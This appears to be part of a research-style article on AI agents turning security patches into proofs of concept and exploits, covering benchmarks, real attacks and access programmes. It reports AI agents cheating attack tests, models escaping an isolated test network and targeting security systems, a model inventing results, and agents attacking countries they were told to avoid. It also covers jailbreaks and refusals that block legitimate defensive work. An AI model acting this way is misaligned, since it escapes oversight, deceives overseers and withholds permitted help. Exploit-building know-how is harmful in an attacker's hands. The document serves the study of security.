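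| Reproduce | A PoC | Proof that the flaw is real, and a test for the patch | Proof that the flaw is real, and a start on an exploit |
| Locate the cause | An explanation of the mistake | Shows where the repair belongs | Suggests other ways to trigger the flaw |
| Fix | A patch | Removes the flaw | Points to the flaw in every copy that nobody has updated |
| Verify | Variants of the PoC, benign inputs, test results | Shows whether the patch holds | Any variant that gets past the patch also works on updated copies |

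A PoC proves to both attacker and defender that the flaw exists, but it usually only crashes the program. An exploit gains the attacker something, such as the ability to run their own code on someone else's machine. Crashing a server can be harmful enough, but turning a crash into control of the program takes more work, which the defender doesn't need to do.

Benign inputs and regression tests are the products an attacker needs least. Only the defender has to keep the program working for its users.

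### The same flaws from both sides

Evaluators can use the same materials to test how well an agent writes patches and PoCs. They grade a patch by running an existing PoC on the patched program. They grade a new PoC by running it on both the vulnerable and repaired versions, and it should crash only the vulnerable one.

SEC-bench tests agents on writing both PoCs and patches for the same 200 flaws. For a PoC, the agent must write an input that makes the sanitizer report the right type of error in the expected place. The best scores Lee and colleagues recorded in 2025 were 18.0% for PoCs and 34.0% for patches. On a subset of 80 flaws, they tried three models in three harnesses, and all nine combinations did better at patching. They explain that a PoC often needs exact bytes, which the models of the time were bad at producing.

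The patching task was also easier to pass, because a patch only had to stop a PoC that the agent already had. In PVBench, about two-fifths of the patches that stopped the PoC and passed the regression tests still failed the developer's test. If the same share of SEC-bench's successful patches were wrong, the 34% would fall to about 20%, close to the score for PoCs.

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) also tested whether agents could find flaws themselves. They set three tasks on each of 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. In Detect, the agent must find and demonstrate a flaw without being told what it is. In Exploit, it receives a report of the flaw and must carry out a specified attack. In Patch, it must block the researchers' attack without breaking the program. Each agent had up to three attempts.

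| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
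| Custom agent, o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

The three commercial coding agents look much better at defence than attack, but this may be due more to their harnesses than their models. With o3-high, Codex patched 90% of the flaws and the researchers' simple agent patched 35%, while their Exploit scores were only ten points apart. Codex has tools for editing code, which help more with patching than with attacking. It also refused 14.1% of the time with o3-high, compared with 0.37% for the simple agent, and those refusals may have lowered its attack score.

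The patches again faced a weak test, because Zhang and colleagues usually had one exploit per flaw. They acknowledge that testing a patch against many exploits would give more confidence in it. Agents scored low on Detect, which uses the same flaws as Exploit and differs mainly in how much the agent knows at the start. Success rose as the researchers supplied the type of weakness, then the title of the bug report, and finally the whole report. A published patch is another source of such information.

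Agents have become much better at writing PoCs since then. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 344 disclosed flaws in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. These programs are far larger and more complicated than most in the original benchmark, but Codex with GPT-5.5 still produced working PoCs for 58% of the flaws. The work also found two previously unknown flaws in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 reward from Google.

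### Proving an attack and proving a fix

An attacker can prove that a program is vulnerable by finding one input that makes it behave unsafely. A defender can't prove a patch correct by testing it, because there are too many inputs to check, so a patch that withstands every attack tried may still be flawed. *CWE-bench* calls offensive success "self-certifying" for this reason, and argues that this is why tests of attack skills have multiplied faster than tests of repair.

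A high patching score is poor evidence that an agent's patches are safe to install, because adding good tests can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. PatchBench's extra checks, for example, cut the best agent's score from 97% to 59%. Further testing doesn't undo an attack that has already worked, but attack scores tend to be too low, because an agent that failed might have succeeded with more time or another attempt. A low attack score is therefore poor evidence that software is safe from an agent.

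Models should also be easier to train to attack than to patch, because a developer who rewards each working exploit will rarely reward a failure by mistake, while one who rewards passing tests will also reward some wrong patches. None of these benchmark studies trained models to compare the two, so how much difference this makes is unknown. Defenders can also use exploits, since each new attack that gets past a patch is a reliable test for the next one. P2Patch's attacking agent produces such tests automatically.

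A working proof-of-concept attack (PoC) proves that the software has a flaw, but not that it is the flaw the evaluator had in mind. SEC-bench Pro points out that an agent may also trigger the intended flaw by a route that the developers' patch doesn't cover. The usual rule rejects such a PoC because it crashes the patched version too, even though the agent has discovered that the patch is incomplete. SEC-bench Pro instead uses a language model to judge the evidence, and reports that 99.1% of the PoCs the model accepts are valid and that the model accepts 97.2% of the valid ones.

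Agents can also cheat when evaluators test their attacks. Evaluators often hide a secret in a file that only a successful attack should be able to read, but an agent may get the secret another way. Evaluators therefore also have to check how the agent got it.

### From patch to attack

An N-day is a vulnerability that the vendor has disclosed or fixed but that is still open on machines without the update. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it. People were already working backwards from patches to attacks by hand when Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of the job in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008). They produced what they called exploits for five Microsoft programs from the patches alone, usually within minutes, and warned that whoever received an update first could attack everyone still waiting for it.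 But they counted any input that broke a chosen safety rule as an exploit, even one that only crashed the program, so many of their results would be PoCs by the definitions used here. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that the technique automated only one of the many steps to a working exploit and worked only in certain cases.

Language models can now do much more of the remaining work. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of its own models on 18 security patches for SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. For SpiderMonkey, the model received the source-code change, without the developers' test, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. For Windows, it had only the compiled programs, material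 derived from them, and Microsoft's short public advisory. It had no internet access, and the Windows flaws were too recent to be in any of the models' training data.

The Firefox exploits had to read a secret file that JavaScript should never be able to reach, and work only on the old version. The Windows exploits had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine, which is called privilege escalation. Each model had three attempts at each flaw.

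| Model | Firefox PoCs | Firefox exploits | Windows PoCs | Windows privilege escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 15 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are fairly close on PoCs but far apart on exploits. An older model, Opus 4.5, had produced only two of the Firefox PoCs. Mythos Preview was also more consistent than Opus 4.8, producing a PoC on all 50 attempts for seven of the 18 Firefox flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so for one.

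Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox proof of concept (PoC) in about 12 minutes and its first exploit in just under an hour. It produced all eight exploits in a total of about 12 hours. On Windows, the PoCs cost about $2,200 in total, and the eight privilege escalations cost $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. By comparison, the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 patched flaws.

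These times matter because fixes reach users slowly even when a vendor is quick. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes its source code as developers change it, so the fixes in the study were public for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. An attacker who started when the first fix appeared could have had an exploit about 18 days before users could install the repaired version. The 18-day estimate is a reconstruction, because all the fixes had been public for at least 90 days when the researchers selected them.

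Microsoft publishes estimates of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. It had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced PoCs for 13 of those 14. This is limited evidence against the ratings, because they concern exploits and a PoC's value here was mostly in causing a crash. The model also achieved privilege escalation with one flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely", which is stronger evidence.

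The results leave out several things that a real attacker would need:

- The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine on its own. In a complete browser, an attacker who controls the engine usually has further barriers to get past.
- The Windows flaws were useful only to someone who could already run a program on the machine, and the researchers had set up the test machine so that memory errors caused an immediate crash, which makes them easier to notice.
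- Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with attacks.
- The models didn't have to find victims, deliver the exploit or avoid detection.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a real campaign needs more than an exploit, but they conclude that a lone operator can turn a month of patches into working exploits in one afternoon for a few thousand dollars. This overstates their results. Fewer than half the patches yielded an exploit, the Firefox ones took 12 hours, and the Windows ones cost nearly $16,000. The times are also for the fastest attempt at each flaw, so an operator would have to run all the attempts at once to match them.

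### A newer test, without source code

*PoCEvolve*, a July 2026 study of PoC generation, reports that attackers and defenders commonly have little besides the fix commit to work from. Users of commercial software often have even less, because the vendor ships only a compiled update. In November, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (*CyberBinGym*, 2026) tested agents in this situation on 100 flaws from 53 open-source projects. The agents received the compiled program before and after the fix, with no source code or description of the flaw. The companies had again disabled their safeguards for the tests.

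| Agent | Produced a PoC | Produced an exploit | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28.11 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $14.90 |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38.34 |

For Codex, this comes to about $140 per successful exploit, including the cost of failed attempts. That is much less than the $2,000 for Windows, but the Windows kernel is a harder target. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

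The balance between attack and defence also seems to have changed since 2025. On PatchBench, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol wrote correct patches for 59.2% of the tasks, even when given a PoC and a crash report. The two benchmarks use different flaws, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that triggering a known flaw is no longer harder for agents than repairing it properly, while taking control of the program remains harder than either.

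Wijayadi and colleagues tested how much the patch helps by running Codex on 20 of the tasks with and without the repaired program. With it, Codex produced 18 PoCs instead of 11 and five exploits instead of two. The gain in PoCs is probably real, but a difference of three exploits could easily be chance. The records of the agents' work also suggest that patches help. In 17 of 26 successful attacks, the patch led directly to the flaw that the agent exploited. In four others, Codex decided the repaired flaw was too weak to be useful and found a better one in the old program.

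The researchers also rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, adding standard protections against memory attacks, and Codex exploited only two of them. The protections probably helped, but by much less than a fall from 20 to two suggests, because Codex often failed to repeat its own successes. Its results in three runs on 20 tasks without these protections imply that when it exploited a task in one run, it exploited that task again in another only about two times in seven. At that rate, it would have repeated only about six of the 20 exploits even without the protections.

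### Attacks on real systems

The clearest case so far involved two serious flaws in PaperCut's software for managing printers. PaperCut announced them on 27 August 2026, and the attack began four days later. The security company GreyNoise traced it to an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, whose AI agents compared the versions from before and after the fix and developed exploits. Less than four hours after starting work, the attacker broke into a real server in Australia. The main campaign started the next morning and reached 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By 2 September it had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half the servers were in education.

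The attacker gained full control of the wider network at only 12 of those organisations. A web firewall blocked the attack on at least one intended victim. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex harness but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the safeguards on American companies' models didn't apply. The agents also broke into organisations in some of the 28 countries the attacker had told them to avoid.

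A second investigation, Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, found the attacker's working files and confirmed that the project began by comparing the two versions. It concluded that AI mainly reduced the human effort of building, debugging and running the campaign, and that the methods were familiar. A person still directed the work and sometimes interrupted it. The attacker had also searched for exploits others had published, so the case doesn't show how far the agents would have got from the patch alone. An organisation that installed the update within four days would have avoided the whole campaign.

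By November, Google had found an attacker using a more automated system. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the system monitored popular web applications for security updates, worked out what each update fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit without human involvement. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that the attacks were real, not just tests.

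Attackers don't always need a patch. In May 2026, Google reported finding an attacker with an exploit that Google believed was developed with AI, for a flaw the software's makers didn't yet know about. It was the first such case Google had identified. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented a large attack.

A hint about a flaw can be enough for agents to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose agents found a flaw well before the public patch, when he had only a rough idea of what it was about. Two serious flaws in PHP leaked in a similar way in October. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, a newsletter article from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, report that attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out. Installing updates faster would not have protected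 anyone during those 12 hours.

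## Who gets the tools, and when fixes and tests are published

An agent that can reproduce a crash for a maintainer can do the same for an attacker. Which of them benefits more depends partly on who AI companies allow to use their strongest models, how much of a benchmark researchers publish, and when software projects make a fix visible. Withholding models, benchmark material or fixes from attackers usually also withholds them from some defenders.

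### Access for verified defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI let ordinary customers use their general models to repair software, but they check who a user is before allowing work that is closer to an attack. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), nobody needs approval to review code, patch known issues or sort security alerts. Users whose work the filters block can apply for one of three levels of access:

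| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Confirming vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on power grids, flight systems and similar infrastructure | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

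Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at all three levels, and normally retains members' data to look for misuse. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and considers whether someone could force an organisation to hand over its access.

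In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the two levels of the company's programme. With ordinary access, software outside the model screens requests about security, and the model itself is trained to refuse some of them. Daybreak Blue removes the screening, and Daybreak Red provides separate models trained to refuse less. In a company test of requests for advanced attack work, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red. So for requests like these, nearly all the refusals came from the model's own training. The test didn't measure how often the models refuse ordinary repair work. In November the company released a successor, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the scope researchers set.

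It is hard to tell attack from defence by reading a request, because a maintainer and an attacker may ask for the same PoC. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example from May, before Blue and Red replaced the earlier levels. A user wanted a PoC for a published flaw in React, a library for building web pages, to check that a fix worked. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool that looks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, it wrote the PoC but wouldn't run the attack on a live website, which only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do. The companies therefore use the person's identity and the target as evidence of purpose.

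In this example, the filter lets someone write a patch but interferes when they try to test it. A maintainer of the weather program could get a new version of `read_length` from any model, but might need approval to get more files meant to break it. Without those files, the maintainer has little more than the old regression tests, which miss many wrong patches.

### What a wrong refusal costs

Companies acknowledge that their filters block legitimate work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop defensive work, including long-running tasks that don't look related to security. If the system that watches for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that another program started through OpenAI's API stops. This is a particular problem for automated patching, where nobody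 may be watching. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates from several companies' models.

Refusals can also distort benchmark results. *CWE-bench* counts a refusal as a failure, and its main results don't separate refusals from bad repairs. If OpenAI's filters had declined 5% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, and those attempts would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest, Astra's score without refusals would have been 64.2% ÷ 0.95 = 67.6%, slightly above the leader's 67.1%. A low refusal rate could therefore change the order of the top four.

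Claude Opus 5.5 scored 19 points higher on Vals AI's CyberBench through the verification programme than with ordinary access, which gives a better idea of how large the effect could be. But about half of the tasks ask for a crashing input, so refusals of attack work probably explain a good part of the gap. AI companies could resolve this uncertainty by publishing refusal rates for patching tasks alone.

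The best argument for restricting access despite these drawbacks is that it gives defenders time. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the company first gave its strongest models to a small group so they could fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. The filters have also improved, though some jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, still work. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

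### How much open-weight models change

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Its developer can't monitor or withdraw it, and further training can remove its refusals at little cost. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that restrictions on individual models therefore offer little protection once hacking capabilities have spread. The PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model, which shows that at least some criminals don't depend on American companies for models.

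The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones at the hardest part of an attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model from July 2026. In one test, on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The testers had turned off the closed models' outside safeguards, so these figures compare the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

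In mid-2026, restricting closed models still denied attackers something valuable, mainly the ability to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Restricting PoCs achieved much less, because Kimi K3 could already produce them for most of the flaws in CyberBinGym, even without source code. Companies therefore have good reason to readily allow requests to reproduce and test a known flaw, and to save their strictest checks for requests involving exploits or live targets.

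Defenders' lead may also be short. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure*, Anthropic expected similar systems to become widely available within six to twelve months. How much this delay helps defenders depends on how many flaws they fix during it, and that requires people with time to review the fixes. In May, most of the serious flaws reported through Project Glasswing still had no patch.

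Restricted access can also disappear without warning. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one safeguard against losing access. A hospital or small government that has downloaded such a model can keep working when a company or another country cuts it off, although attackers can also download the model and use it without being bound by a company's rules.

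### Publishing the tests

A patching benchmark contains much of what an attacker would want: vulnerable programs that build, inputs that trigger the flaws, and tests that show whether an attack worked. It could also help someone train an attacking agent, and Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to train such agents in similar environments.

Publishing a whole benchmark makes its mistakes easier to find. Scores have been distorted by tests that reject good patches and by answers left where the agent could reach them, and outsiders can check for these faults only if they have the tasks. Anyone can also run a new agent on a public benchmark without asking its owner. But attackers can immediately use a published proof of concept for an unpatched flaw, and even a harmless task becomes less useful as a test once models have trained on the answer.

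Evaluators can limit a release to flaws that developers have already fixed. Most benchmarks built on CVEs or OSS-Fuzz do this in effect, and the extra harm is often small because the fix, and sometimes the PoC, is already public. But some flaws recorded as fixed in OSS-Fuzz were not, so evaluators should run every PoC on the current version of the software before publishing it. They should also consider how many people still run old versions, since thousands of hospitals may still be using software without the fix.

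A held-out test set doesn't help attackers unless it leaks, and it keeps the answers out of training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers. So the company built a private set from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. But other people have to trust the owner of a private set to describe the tasks and grading accurately.

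CWE-bench combines public and private tasks, and its owners will test other agents on the private tasks if asked. Because the researchers planted the flaws, an exploit for one of the public tasks doesn't work on anyone's installed software. Attackers can still learn a technique from it, but it helps them much less than a PoC for a real flaw would. For most purposes, planted flaws and old, widely installed fixes are the best material to publish in full.

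Records of agents' work also need checking before publication. While attempting the private V8 tasks, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit. Publishing the record of that run would have given attackers both flaws before Google could fix them. *CWE-bench* released 4,400 records of attempts on its public tasks, which use real open-source projects. An agent auditing such a project could easily find a flaw that nobody planted.

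### Ninety days, and the fix that everyone can read

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainers and withholds the details while they prepare a fix. The finder usually sets a deadline so that maintainers can't leave users exposed indefinitely. The best-known deadline is 90 days, which Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has used since 2014. If a fix arrives in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

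The customary 90-day deadline makes most sense if few other people are likely to find the same flaw in that time. Agents make this less safe to assume, because two attackers with similar models may well find similar flaws. That favours shorter deadlines, but maintainers may need longer ones to handle the number of reports. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater control of the machine. If the company reported them all at once with a 90-day deadline, the kernel's developers would have to fix more than four a day. A single deadline for every flaw works badly at that volume, so finders and maintainers need to agree on an order, with the most dangerous flaws first.

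An open-source project can give away a flaw well before any deadline by committing the fix. The patch gap then has two parts:

patch gap = time from public fix to release + time from release to installation.

The 19-day median that Xiao and colleagues found for Firefox covers only the first part. Leaving the developer's test out of the public commit is sensible but isn't enough, because Claude Mythos Preview wrote its Firefox proofs of concept without the tests.

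Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a roughly monthly schedule to a weekly one. If each fix went out in the next update, the average wait would be half the interval, so this change would cut it from about two weeks to three or four days. Vendors of closed software can publish the fix and the repaired program together, which removes the wait for a release but not the wait for users to install it. Xiao and colleagues report that Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart on day 11. By comparison, the PaperCut attack began four days after the announcement.

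Releasing faster leaves less time to catch a wrong patch. An incomplete fix can be worse than a late one, because it shows attackers where to look while users believe they are safe. PyYAML's first fix, for example, used a blacklist that attackers could bypass. If a fix breaks a useful feature, users may put off the next update.

To reduce this conflict, projects should do as much checking as they can before the public commit, then release as soon as possible after it. Suppose checking a patch properly takes two days. If the patch is still private, the delay helps only attackers who already know about the flaw or find it for themselves. If the patch is in a public repository, the delay also helps any attacker who reads the repository with a capable agent. Many open-source projects review and test code in public, so they would need a private place to work on security fixes and enough trusted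 people to do that work.

If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, waiting is much harder to justify. A project might switch off the affected feature for a few days, and network providers can block known attacks. These measures don't repair the program, but they give the maintainer time to get the patch right.

### Do attackers gain first?

Zhuo and colleagues think that agents will help attackers unless defenders change their approach. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so criminals concentrated on valuable targets or used the same simple attack on everyone. An agent can tailor attacks to thousands of smaller targets, and it doesn't have to be reliable. If an attempt costs *c*, a success brings in *v* and the chance of success is *p*, the attacker makes a profit whenever

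*p* × *v* > *c*.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate from March 2026 that a full attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about £65. No public model had completed that attack, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the price. But if a successful attack on a real network brought in £6,500, an attacker would profit on average if more than 1% of attempts succeeded.

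Some argue that attackers gain from agents first because they can use an agent's unreliable work as soon as they have it, while defenders have to check a patch, release it and wait for users to install it. A maintainer couldn't accept patches that were right only 1% of the time. The argument is persuasive for low-effort attacks on many targets, where an attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails.

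It is weaker for attacks that need stealth. The same British estimate came with a warning that AI-run attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, and a failed attempt can alert the victim. Attackers also have to do some checking. In a 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude against about 30 organisations, people had to check the model's work because it exaggerated its findings and invented results. The attackers had also persuaded the model that the work was defensive testing, a lie that identity checks would make harder to tell.

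Defenders have advantages that the profit calculation leaves out. They can test their own code before anyone else sees it, and one good fix protects every copy that installs it. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the database program SQLite that only attackers had known about, and the developers patched it before anyone exploited it.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders must build attacking agents themselves to use these advantages. They propose tests that cover every stage of an attack, agents trained in realistic environments, and strict rules that confine those agents to isolated, audited networks. The findings would then help train separate agents that only defend, and developers could release these defensive agents widely.

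Defenders do need attacking skill, because a patch that nobody has tried to bypass is poorly tested. The separation between defensive and offensive agents is less convincing, because Zhuo and colleagues' defensive agents would find the cause of a flaw in order to repair it, and the cause is one of the most useful things an attacker can learn. An agent that can check its own patch must also be able to produce proofs of concept. It might still be unable to build complete exploits, which would be a worthwhile limit.

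Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, in which GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs and Astra did so in none. Better training seems to help, but anyone who builds an attacking agent still needs a network that can contain it if that training fails.

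### The organisations that update slowly

The balance is probably worst for organisations that can't install updates quickly. Factories and hospitals often depend on machines that they can stop only at set times, or whose software only the manufacturer can change. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on research about "trailing-edge" organisations, which have old systems and few staff, and conclude that well-resourced defenders may gain from AI while these organisations fall further behind. Every published fix shows attackers a flaw that such organisations may still have months or years later.

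Money for defensive AI will help some organisations that are slow to update. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and Anthropic has a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. But credits don't make it easier to restart a machine that has to run all week so that a patch can be installed. Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing the number of flaws by moving critical code to languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, and by adding protections that block whole types of exploit. This would help slow-updating organisations most, but only once they replace their old software. Until then, isolating vulnerable machines from the internet may protect them more than producing patches faster.

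### Evidence that could settle it

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said it was uncertain whether AI would benefit attackers or defenders more. Attackers have since become much faster at turning fixes into exploits. This strengthens the case that attackers benefit more, but it doesn't show how many attacks defenders prevented over the same period by finding flaws first.

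Several measurements would help more than another comparison of benchmark scores:

- **The race after a fix.** Researchers could record when a fix became public, when the first attack came and when 90% of users had updated, with separate figures for small and slow-updating organisations. Defenders are gaining if updates speed up more than attacks do.
- **The supply of flaws.** Successive models could audit the same program as its developers repair it. If each new model finds fewer serious flaws, defenders can eventually leave attackers with little to exploit. If the number stays high, they can't rely on finding everything first.
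- **Overlap.** If attackers often use flaws that defenders' agents had already found and reported, early access is finding the right flaws, and fixing them faster would prevent real attacks.
- **Failed fixes.** Projects could publish how many agent-written patches they later had to reverse or repair again. A high rate would weaken the case for faster releases.

AI companies could also test their own access programmes. They can't admit every applicant at once, so they could choose at random which equally qualified organisations to admit first. Comparing how quickly the admitted and waiting organisations fixed serious flaws, and how often attackers broke into each group, would show how much access to the strongest models protects the organisations that have it.
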